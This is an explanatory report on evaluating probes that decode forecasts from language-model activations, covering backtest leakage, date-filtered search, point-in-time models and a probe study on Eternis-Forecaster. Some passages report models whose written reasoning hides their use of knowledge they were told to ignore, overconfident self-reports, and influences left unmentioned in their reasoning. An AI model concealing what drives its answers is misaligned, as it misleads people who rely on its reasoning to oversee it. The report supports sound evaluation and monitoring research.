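Backtesting uses events that have already happened, so researchers don't have to wait for an outcome. They choose a past date, give the model only information available then, decode its predictions and compare them with what happened next. They can test a year of predictions in an afternoon and repeat the test on each new decoder. The method works only if no information from after the chosen date gets into the test, and Paleka and colleagues list many ways that such information gets in.

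Sometimes a forecaster can infer the answer just from knowing that the question has resolved. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 and that the answer is already settled can rule out a yes. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. Like the mid-year problem with the plants, it comes from selecting questions that happen to have resolved. Paleka and colleagues found it in existing benchmarks. In a dataset from Halawi and colleagues, made up of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason.

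A decoder can benefit without reasoning about the date. When questions like the one about Sudan ask whether something will happen before a distant date, nearly all that resolve early resolve as "yes". A probe trained on those early resolutions can learn to treat a distant deadline as a sign of truth. Testers can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test, which excludes a question about a civil war before 2036 even though its answer is certain.

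#### Questions written from later news

Some researchers generate questions from news reports to get more than forecasting platforms supply. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built a collection called Daily Oracle this way. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they picked six articles and had a language model summarise the new events in them. A model then wrote two yes/no questions per article, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and two multiple-choice questions. Each question was then scored on seven criteria, including whether anyone could have answered it before the article appeared. The whole process produced 31,510 questions.

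News reports cover what happened and seldom what failed to happen, and the filter cannot easily remove this bias. One question is whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question nearly reveals that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are too specific in this way, though they admit that the judgement is subjective. The bias can also leave questions out. A company that closes in early 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero.

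To measure how much these patterns reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the text of the earlier questions and tested it on later ones. The model had no news articles and could not have seen the events, but its accuracy on the four-option questions was as high as 80%, where guessing gives 25%. When they regenerated questions with newer models and better prompts, its accuracy was 55%. It also scored 55% on Metaculus questions, where guessing gives 50%.

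This result raises a serious concern about training probes on such a dataset. A probe can pick up wording as easily as DeBERTa can, and so appear to have found foresight in the model's activations. Running a text-only classifier on the same questions takes little compute and would help check for this. Dai and colleagues mainly found that models' accuracy on these questions declined steadily over the five years. This trend may be more reliable than the absolute scores, since wording cues that work equally well in every year would not produce a decline.

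For the chemical plants, researchers can avoid the problem by taking a list of plants that existed at the start of the period, including those that have since closed, and asking the same question about each one. Accident reports then don't influence which questions get asked. However, fixed templates produce a narrow range of questions. Half of the questions that Paleka and colleagues counted in the benchmark ForecastBench come from a database of armed conflicts and follow two patterns.

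#### Training order, shared causes and copied forecasts

The labelled events used to train a decoder all have to precede the events used to test it. If researchers split plants at random between training and testing, a leak from October can end up in the training set and a related, earlier leak from March in the test set. Paleka and colleagues give the example of training on who won an election and then asking who will win the primaries.

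Shared causes also make testing harder, since one bad batch of valves can decide many outcomes at once. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that does so one-third of the time. A forecaster who honestly says 1/2 gets an average log score of −0.69 per flip whichever coin it is (higher is better). One who says 2/3 gets −0.64 if the guess about the coin is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. Over many flips, a forecaster who guessed right will almost certainly beat the honest one. If a team backtests 50 decoders and keeps the best, it may have picked one that happened to guess right about the valves. Testing on several separate periods, each with its own starting date, makes this less likely.

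The model may also have read other people's forecasts. Since May 2023, for example, people had been publicly betting and arguing about whether an AI system would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A decoder that matches the crowd on such questions could be reading the model's memory of the crowd's opinion, which is the informed-opinion problem again. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast, and even giving the system that forecast.

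### Search results from the future

Many forecasting systems let the model search the web, and researchers who backtest them usually rely on the search engine's date filter. Paleka and colleagues found individual cases where this filter failed. A search for Nihon Hidankyo limited to January to September 2024 returned a page mentioning its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. They also found that search ranking can leak information even when the pages themselves do not. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about American politics, probably because the search engine's current ranking reflects the events of that day in 2021.

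El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff. They generated 10 to 20 searches for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions and set the filter to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded each page from 0 (nothing useful from after the cutoff) to 4 (reveals the answer).

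| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page of major leakage (grade 3 or 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some pages kept their original date after their owners updated the text. For example, a database of missile launches first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages had an old article with a sidebar linking to current headlines, or displayed the wrong date for their last update. Omissions could also indicate the answer. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 with no war in it.

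To measure the effect of leaked answers, El Lahib and colleagues had the same model forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its training data ended. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with only clean documents, barely better than answering 0.5 every time. With documents graded 3 or 4, it was 0.108, so almost all of the apparent skill came from the leak. The researchers chose these questions because at least one page revealed the answer, so the effect would be smaller on an ordinary set. They also used one model to grade the documents and make the forecasts, so it could misread a document the same way in both tasks, though its grades agreed reasonably well with people's on 134 documents.

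Removing suspicious pages afterwards only partly solves the problem, because some leaks get past the filter. Paleka and colleagues point out that the filter will also remove a page that reported a wrong expectation in 2022 and a correction in 2023, although a forecaster in 2022 would have read the wrong version and might have believed it. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies of the web with reliable dates. One system, from the company FutureSearch, already uses them, but it ranks the copies with live Google results, so the ranking can still leak later information. An older or simpler search method would prevent that but would probably give worse results.

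The same problem arises at the chemical plants when an engineer corrects a maintenance log after an accident, because a model that reads the log later sees the correction under the old date. Paleka and colleagues mention a similar case in finance, where Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002 and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest on plant records therefore needs copies saved before the accident.

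### Training cutoffs and pretended ignorance

Even without a search engine, the model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers usually publish a cutoff date to tell users when answers may be out of date, but it doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it knew of no meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. They caution that the press was already discussing a November meeting in October, so the model may have guessed the date.

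The safest test uses only events from after the model's release, provided that nobody has since added newer facts to its system prompt. Using events from at least a few months after the stated training cutoff is a reasonable compromise. But the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, and new models replace old ones quickly, so there are fewer past events to test on, and most are short-term. A fair comparison of several models has even fewer, because the events must come after the latest of the models' cutoffs.

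One way to use older events is to tell the model to ignore what it knows about them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and about 276 after it. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, whose answers they could not have learned.

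The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars appear so often in training data. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap but did not remove it. The three models trained specifically for reasoning had larger gaps than the other six (0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score). Almost 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it would not have revealed the leak.

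Li and colleagues give good evidence that question difficulty alone does not explain why the models did worse on the later questions. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243), while the models' average rose from 0.11 to 0.24. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good on questions that neither could have seen.

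None of these experiments used a decoder, but decoders would probably make the problem worse. Li and colleagues conclude that their instructions changed the models' output but not their stored knowledge. A decoder is meant to recover stored knowledge that is missing from the output. If the outcome of an election is still in the activations, a good decoder should find it, and a backtest would count this as a correct prediction.

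### Models trained only on old text

Another solution is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced a family of such models that can follow instructions. One was trained only on text available up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades of events for testing. *NoLBERT* (2025) also sets a starting date, using only text from 1976 to 1995, so that the model doesn't mix up language from different periods. For example, "running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century.

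The largest recent effort is by Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of dated web text and released one version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They also filtered the data they used to teach the models to follow instructions, removing examples that referred to later events.

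These models can be used to estimate how much leakage inflates a result. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares picking stocks using a model whose training text ends the year before the news it scores with using the 2024 version to score every year's news. For the instruction-following DatedGPT model, the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65 when the model was trained on later text. For the 4-billion-parameter model from Kelly and colleagues, it rose from 3.37 to 3.52. The paper also tests whether the cutoff is real by measuring how well a model predicts text from different years. A model with a 2020 cutoff became steadily worse on later text, as expected if the cutoff is real.

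Researchers could train a probe on a model whose training data ends in 2013, using only labels from 2013 or earlier, and check the decoded ten-year predictions today. Kelly and colleagues already do something similar by using their models' internal numbers to forecast stock returns.

The main limitation is that the models are weak. Kelly and colleagues' largest model averages 58.1% over seven standard tests, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size, and 58.5% for the much smaller Gemma-3-1B. These results are less favourable than their claim that removing later text reduces performance very little. The gap with Gemma-3-4B is small on everyday common sense (72.2% against 76.0% on HellaSwag) and very large on easy science questions (54.4% against 81.8%). A model that does poorly on science questions may have few beliefs about corrosion to decode.

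Researchers also can't move a probe from one of these models to a larger one, because its weights are specific to one model's activations. A successful backtest would show that the method of training probes can work, but not that a probe on the model that reviews the plants is accurate.

### Outcomes decades away

Neither a live test nor a backtest on a recent model will soon show whether a tank will empty within 30 years. The checkers can look for a near-term indicator, an event whose outcome will be known sooner and would change their estimate of whether the tank will empty in that time.

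Suppose the estimated chance that the tank empties within 30 years is 2%. Next year a crew will test the relief valve, which has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, the estimate for the tank rises to 11%, and if it passes, the estimate falls to 1%. (These numbers are consistent, since 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.) One measure of how much information the valve test gives about the tank uses p(1 − p), the expected Brier score of someone who states the correct probability p.

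- Before the valve test: 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.
- After it, on average: 0.1 × (0.11 × 0.89) + 0.9 × (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0187.
- Share of the uncertainty removed: 0.0009/0.0196, or about 4.6%.

The accident is 11 times as likely if the valve has failed as if it is sound. But testing the valve removes, on average, less than a twentieth of the uncertainty about the accident, because the valve will probably pass and a pass barely changes the estimate.

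The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find the best indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named earlier events that would change it. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how much their probability of extinction would change if it happened or didn't.

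From these estimates, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, the expected change in belief from learning the answer, as a percentage of the maximum possible. They compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular ones from forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. The best question in the whole set was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It reached only 6.34% of the maximum, so someone who learned the answer would still have most of their uncertainty left. The best popular question reached 0.28%.

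The eight people behind these figures were predicting what they would think, and they spent no more than a minute on some of the forecasts. No one can check whether they change their minds as predicted until the questions begin to resolve in 2030. The experts put more weight on questions about AI capabilities and whether developers had aligned their systems, while the superforecasters looked for concrete harm.

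An indicator can stand in for the final outcome only if there is good independent evidence linking the two. If a decoder correctly predicts that the relief valve will fail, this supports its reading of the valve. It is not evidence that a failed valve raises the risk to the tank from 1% to 11%, which is still an engineering judgement. An indicator works best as a substitute when it is a necessary step on most routes to the accident and engineers have seen the remaining steps follow in other plants. It works badly if the accident could easily happen another way, or if the decoder predicts valve tests well for reasons unrelated to the tank, such as knowing the supplier.

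The checkers could also decode the link between the valve and the tank by asking for the risk to the tank if the valve fails and if it passes. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions based on the institute's study, does this with human forecasters by pairing the extinction question with four indicators. Only one of the two conditions for each indicator will come true, so at least half of these forecasts can never be scored, and the rest can't be scored until the final outcome is known.

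#### What 25-year forecasts have shown

A few forecasts are old enough to check directly. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes in national borders. By 2022 they could score all the 25-year forecasts. They chose slow-moving subjects, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years, so that prediction would be neither hopeless nor trivial.

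*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, reports that specialists beat generalists at forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders. On 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists had an AUROC of 0.97 and generalists 0.89, while the easiest border forecasts, at five years, reached 0.86. Accuracy also declined faster with time on borders, where specialists had no short-term advantage. This gives some support to using short-range results as a guide to long-range ones within the same subject, but the support is thin because the study had small samples, rushed forecasters and a probability scale that the researchers themselves call flawed.

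Tetlock and colleagues also examined whether people's short- and long-range probabilities fit together, which the checkers can do for a decoder without waiting at all. If an event has a constant probability f each year, independent of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% yearly risk becomes 63.4% over a century. People often miss this and give nearly the same probability for 5 years as for 25. Decoded predictions would contain the same mistake if they gave a valve a 2% chance of failing this year and a 2% chance of failing within 25 years, unless there were a reason to expect the risk to fall. A constant 2% yearly risk would imply about a 40% chance over 25 years. Even if the two predictions were consistent, the yearly figure could still be wrong.

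A 25-year record contains only a few events, and some of them almost turned out differently. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if they had. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

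## What have probes of forecasting models found?

Most of the evidence comes from one paper. In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on a language model that forecasts news events, and compared the probes' readings with what happened. Their best probe gave better-calibrated probabilities than those in the model's written output, but it was no better at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

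### What the probe predicts

The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained further by rewarding forecasts that turned out to be right. Its questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They had one language model write three questions from each of 248,321 news articles, and another discard unclear questions and remove hints. Removing hints mattered because over 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained the answer. After all the filters, 52,183 training questions remained. The 302 test questions came from other news outlets, resolved between May and August 2025, and passed a final manual check.

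The questions have short answers, usually a name or a place. One asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing, and the answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court. Most prompts also contain extracts from up to five news articles, all published at least a month before the question resolved. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer and states the probability that the answer is right. A separate language model then judges whether the answer matches the outcome.

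The probe predicts whether the model's answer will turn out to be correct, rather than predicting the event directly. If the model answers "Westminster Magistrates' Court" and the probe gives 0.7, we can read this as a 70% chance that the hearing takes place there. If the probe gives 0.1, the hearing will probably be somewhere else, but we don't learn where. With a yes/no question, we would also learn the likely answer from a low score, because a 10% chance that "no leak" is correct means a 90% chance of a leak.

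With this target, a probe can score well by learning which questions the model finds easy. Some questions require hardly any forecasting. For example, one asks where the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge will take place, which a model can answer if it knows Club Brugge's home ground.

### Three ways of pooling activations

The simplest probes read the activations on one token. Sarfati and colleagues combine the activations from the whole prompt and the reasoning so far, in one of three ways:

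- Mean pooling takes the plain average over all the tokens.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average. The probe learns a list of numbers q, multiplies it with each token's activations to get a score s, and weights the token in proportion to e^s. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
- Covariance pooling records which features rise and fall together. The probe learns two ways of compressing each token's activations into 64 numbers. It multiplies each number in the first set by each in the second, and averages the products over all the tokens.

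Covariance pooling can distinguish some passages that mean pooling cannot. Suppose each token has only two activations. One passage has tokens (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both passages average to (0, 0), so mean pooling gives the same result for each. Their covariances differ because the average product of the two activations is 1 in the first passage and −1 in the second.

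After pooling, each probe applies the usual weights and sigmoid function, and is trained to minimize log loss. Sarfati and colleagues tried all three methods at each of the model's 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning, for a total of 756 combinations. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21, read late in the reasoning.

### Better calibration, but no better ranking

The main test used ten responses to each of the 302 questions.

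| | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.756 | 0.758 |

The model's stated probabilities were about right below 0.5 and much too high above it. Answers it gave a probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right only 44%. The probe's probabilities stayed close to the actual frequencies across the whole range.

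The equal AUROC scores matter because a method can repair calibration without learning anything new about individual answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.93 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers with 0.75 confidence, of which 44 are right. Its ECE is 0.27 and its AUROC is 0.63. Replacing every 0.93 with 0.70 and every 0.75 with 0.44 reduces ECE to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.63 because the answers are still in the same order.

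This correction needs no access to activations. Researchers can fit it on questions that have already resolved and apply it to new ones, so it is the obvious baseline for the probe. Sarfati and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, using a model already trained to give accurate confidence. They applied isotonic regression, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match past results while keeping their order. On 580 answers to competition problems, the corrected confidence was better calibrated than the probe (an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked answers better than the best alternative (an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865). On forecasts, where the probe had no advantage in ranking, a correction of this kind would probably achieve much of the probe's improvement.

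Other forecasting systems improve calibration without a probe. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes applying statistical corrections to a language model's forecasts, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports much better calibration from training on resolved questions. The work by Chandak and colleagues is the most relevant because it uses the same 302 questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. One version first learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and they describe its stated probabilities as nearly perfectly calibrated.

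Sarfati and colleagues conclude that "overconfidence is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", meaning that the model represents the right level of confidence internally but misstates it. This may be true, but the probe's calibration is weak evidence for it, because that calibration could come from the probe's own training. A table that converts 0.93 to 0.70 would also be well calibrated without revealing anything about the model's self-knowledge.

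#### How precise is the ECE result?

The paper gives no confidence interval for either ECE value in the main test. The 3,020 responses answer only 302 questions, and responses to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would not score zero, because the fraction of correct answers in each bin varies by chance. If the responses were independent and spread evenly over ten bins, that forecaster's expected ECE would be about 0.02. If all ten responses to a question always shared the same result, it would be about 0.06. The probe's 0.044 is between these values, so this test may be too small to distinguish the probe from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Without an interval, it is also hard to know how large the gap between the probe and stated confidence is.

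The choice of probe could also inflate the result. Sarfati and colleagues appear to have scored all 756 combinations of layer and pooling method on the test questions, then picked the best, whose score would be partly due to luck. Neighbouring layers gave similar results, which suggests that luck was not the main cause, but a fresh set of questions would give a fairer estimate.

### What the probe may be detecting

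Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten responses to a question have the same activations at that point, so these probes give them the same score, and their success in ranking must come from differences between questions. The layer-21 probe reads much more text but has about the same AUROC, so it too may mainly distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

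*No Answer Needed*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, found a similar signal for ordinary factual questions. It trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using only the activations after the model had read the question. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions and did better than the models' own predictions of success. They worked less well on questions that required mathematical reasoning. When a model replied "I don't know", the probe's score was usually low. These results make it plausible that models represent something like "I know this". But the questions were about established facts, so the results do not show whether a similar signal tracks uncertainty about the future.

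Much of what these probes detect may come from the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues had a language model check whether the news extracts in the prompt mentioned the correct answer. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. A classifier that saw only the prompt's text might learn to spot the easier cases, for instance because the extracts name one obvious candidate. The controls for the forecasting probes included shuffled labels and, for one model, the length of the reasoning, but neither rules out this explanation.

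A further experiment tested whether a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, held answers that it did not give. The researchers made it answer immediately, with its reasoning left blank. This answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the other candidates to which the model gave noticeable probability. The researchers interpreted these errors as real ignorance. The experiment used the model's output probabilities, so it does not rule out knowledge hidden in the activations, but it gives no reason to expect any.

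### Results on other questions and models

Sarfati and colleagues also tested the probe on questions from Sky Sports and Al Jazeera, news sources that differ from the training set. They then trained new probes on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, general-purpose models that had no extra training in forecasting for this study.

| Model and questions | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|
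| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, main test | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, main test | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe did better than stated confidence in every row, but its calibration was much worse on the Al Jazeera questions. Its probabilities there were off by 14 percentage points on average, a larger error than the model's stated confidence had in the main test. Anyone who relied on the probe's earlier calibration error of 0.044 would have been badly misled about these questions. Stated confidence also ranked the Al Jazeera answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.587.

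The GLM experiments were better designed in that the researchers chose the layer and type of probe using separate validation questions. The probes also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. The large ECE improvements partly reflect the models' initial overconfidence, which means a simple correction would also have had more error to remove.

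#### Answers drafted in the reasoning

The GLM probes read the model's reasoning up to its final answer. Models often draft the answer or its probability earlier, so a probe could detect that draft instead of information the model hadn't written down. Sarfati and colleagues call this leakage and repeated the comparison without the affected responses.

Only 423 of GLM-4.7-Flash's 2,960 responses included a usable statement of confidence and did not give the answer in the reasoning. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of stated confidence (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111). Because the interval includes zero, this result does not show that the probe ranks answers better. For GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers removed responses that stated a probability during the reasoning, which left 1,747. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.110 higher (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149).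 This is the paper's best evidence that a probe can separate right forecasts from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does.

#### Could the models have known the outcomes?

These controls do not address leakage in the other sense, where the model learned the outcome during training. The first check for that is to compare the dates of the outcomes with those of the training data.

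| Model | Release | Could training have included the outcomes (May–August 2025)? |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Underlying Qwen3-8B weights: April 2025 | Very unlikely |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2025 | Unclear |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 19 January 2026 | Possibly |

The main result passes this check because Qwen3-8B was released before any test question resolved, and Eternis then trained it on OpenForesight questions that had resolved by April 2025. The LessWrong forum post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* relies on the same check of release dates.

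GLM-4.7-Flash does not pass, because it was released more than four months after the last test question resolved, according to two services that host it (Vultr's *GLM 4.7 Flash* and OpenRouter's *Z.ai*, 2026). A model's training data can end well before its release, so the date does not prove that the model was trained on any of the outcomes. Its severe overconfidence also suggests that it did not memorize most of them. But if it memorized even some, the probe could score higher by learning to separate memorized answers from guesses, and its score would partly measure memorization.

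GLM-4.5-Air's release year does not establish whether the model could have learned the outcomes in training, so the paper's best ranking result is also uncertain evidence about forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* takes the more usual precaution of using only questions that resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Chandak and colleagues warn that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value as newer models appear. A better test for GLM-4.7-Flash is already available in the public release of OpenForesight, which includes 330 Al Jazeera questions from the first quarter of 2026. The model came out on 19 January, so its training data at release could not have included the answers to questions that resolved after that date.

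### Removing evidence from the prompt

Sarfati and colleagues also asked whether the model's written reasoning shows which news articles influenced its forecast. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and generated three new responses. They compared the average stated probability and the wording of the reasoning in these responses with those in three responses to the full prompt.

This produced 1,303 comparisons. The researchers counted an article as influential if the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, which happened in 460 comparisons. In 107 of the 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two responses to the same prompt. The output of an attention probe at layer 20 still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all the experiments that changed the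 evidence, the figure was 83.6%.

The model disclosed the influence of false evidence much more often. When the researchers added a misleading article to each of 489 prompts, the model accepted and cited the article in 81.2% of cases. In only 12 cases (2.5%), the article influenced the model but the model didn't mention it.

The probe responds to changes that are not mentioned in the model's reasoning, but the paper's description of it as a "lie detector" is too strong. The researchers identified the 107 cases by a change in the model's stated probability, which anyone can see by running the prompt with and without the article. Using the probe requires the same two runs, so here it finds no influence that isn't already visible in the stated probabilities. It does show that the activations shift along with the forecast, which is useful but unsurprising, since the model computes its forecast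 from them.

Some of the 460 changes may also be due to chance. If the stated probability varies between responses to the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, two averages of three responses would differ by more than 0.05 over half the time, even if no article were removed. The probe reads the same responses, so it could follow these random changes too. More responses per prompt would make it easier to identify the articles that affected the forecast.

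None of this tests the forecasts against later events. A probe could track every change in the model's confidence and still give a wrong forecast.

### Who ran the experiments

Researchers at Goodfire and Eternis wrote the paper, and both companies would benefit from a positive result. Eternis builds AI forecasting systems, according to the investor F4 Fund. Goodfire sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, including Silico, a platform with an agent that plans and runs experiments. Silico costs businesses $1,000 per user per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer.

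Silico also ran the paper's experiments. Sarfati and colleagues state that it worked autonomously with human feedback, and that they carefully reviewed the designs, code and findings. An agent can quickly try many analyses, which makes it more important to fix the choice of probe before looking at the test questions. This is no reason to dismiss the results, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting the interval that includes zero and the mathematics test that the probe lost. An independent team could repeat the main comparison on newer questions and include recalibrated confidence and a text-only classifier. Repeating the GLM experiments exactly would be harder, because they seem to use an unreleased version of the prompts.

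### Other probes and events after training

An earlier paper, *Does It Know?* (2023), introduced Temporally Measured Events (TYMES), a dataset of dated true and falsified facts from news articles. The dates let researchers test probes on facts from after a model's training cutoff. The paper also extended Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that trains probes without truth labels. The resulting probe, UCCS, uses a model's activations to classify statements as true, false or uncertain. Discarding the statements it marked uncertain improved accuracy on the rest across several models and tasks.

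If a model has no information about an event after its cutoff, the correct reading in TYMES is "uncertain" whether or not the event happened, just as it is for the number of stars in the Milky Way. TYMES therefore tests something other than forecasting skill. The paper describes the dataset as a toy.

Few studies seem to have tested probes on specific world events that happened after the model's training. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* uses a similar method, applying a single linear readout to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B. This produces usable forecasts, but the task is to continue numerical series, not to predict specific events. The stock-return forecasts by Kelly and colleagues also do not decode claims about particular events.

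In the main study, Sarfati and colleagues decoded the chance that an answer was right, after the model had read a question and some news about it. Even this study does not test the kind of decoder needed in the chemical plant example. That decoder would have to read the probability of a leak at each plant, whether or not the model had been asked to predict one, and its predictions would have to be recorded before the year began.

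## What can an expensive expert investigation settle?

Investigators can settle claims like the one about the corroded valve without waiting for a future event, but someone has to pay for the work. A laboratory can run an assay, auditors can read a program line by line, and a statistical office can survey thousands of households. The checkers then depend on these investigators, who are sometimes wrong and sometimes make the same mistakes as the model.

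Medical researchers face this problem whenever they evaluate a new diagnostic test. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) points out that most conditions have no single error-free test to compare the new one with, so a panel of experts may have to decide who has the disease. Medical researchers' methods suit decoders well, with the decoder in place of the new test.

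### How to run the investigation

Suppose the decoder gives a probability of corrosion for each of 100 valves. As with a forecast, the checkers should write the resolution rules first. They might count a valve as corroded if its wall has lost a tenth of its thickness at any point, and state how the crew will measure the thickness. For a code audit, they would specify the version of the program, the kind of flaw and what would demonstrate it, such as an input that crashes the program.

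The crew should not know what the decoder reported. An inspector who expects corrosion will look harder for it and may mistake an ambiguous mark for corrosion. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial of two bowel scans, calls the resulting error incorporation bias and warns that it can make a test look more accurate than it is. If the crew receives only the valves that the decoder reported as corroded, they can guess the reading from the work order, so the list should mix valves with high and low readings.

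Withholding the reading can deprive auditors of a useful hint. If a decoder reports a flaw in one function out of thousands, auditors who don't know which function to examine may never find it, and the checkers would wrongly record a miss for the decoder. The checkers can avoid this by asking the auditors about ten functions, only one of which the decoder flagged. The METRIC protocol mentions another option, in which the panel gives a verdict without the test result, then sees the result and decides again. The trial's planners rejected it because it would take too much of the experts' time.

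Two investigators should judge each case separately, because a single verdict doesn't show how often investigators make mistakes. If that costs too much, both can judge just a sample of the cases. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear disorder, divided six experts into two panels of three. Each panel reviewed a random share of the patients, and both panels reviewed 20 of the same patients so that the researchers could measure how well the panels agreed.

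The checkers also need a rule for disagreements. They could pay for a better measurement, ask a third investigator, or have the first two discuss the case until they agree. Discussion reliably produces agreement, but the agreed verdict may still be wrong. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease from written summaries. Their average degree of consensus was 52% when they worked alone and 94% after they met, but their average confidence did not rise from its initial 85%. Checkers who use discussion should keep the original verdicts, because only those show how often the experts agree independently.

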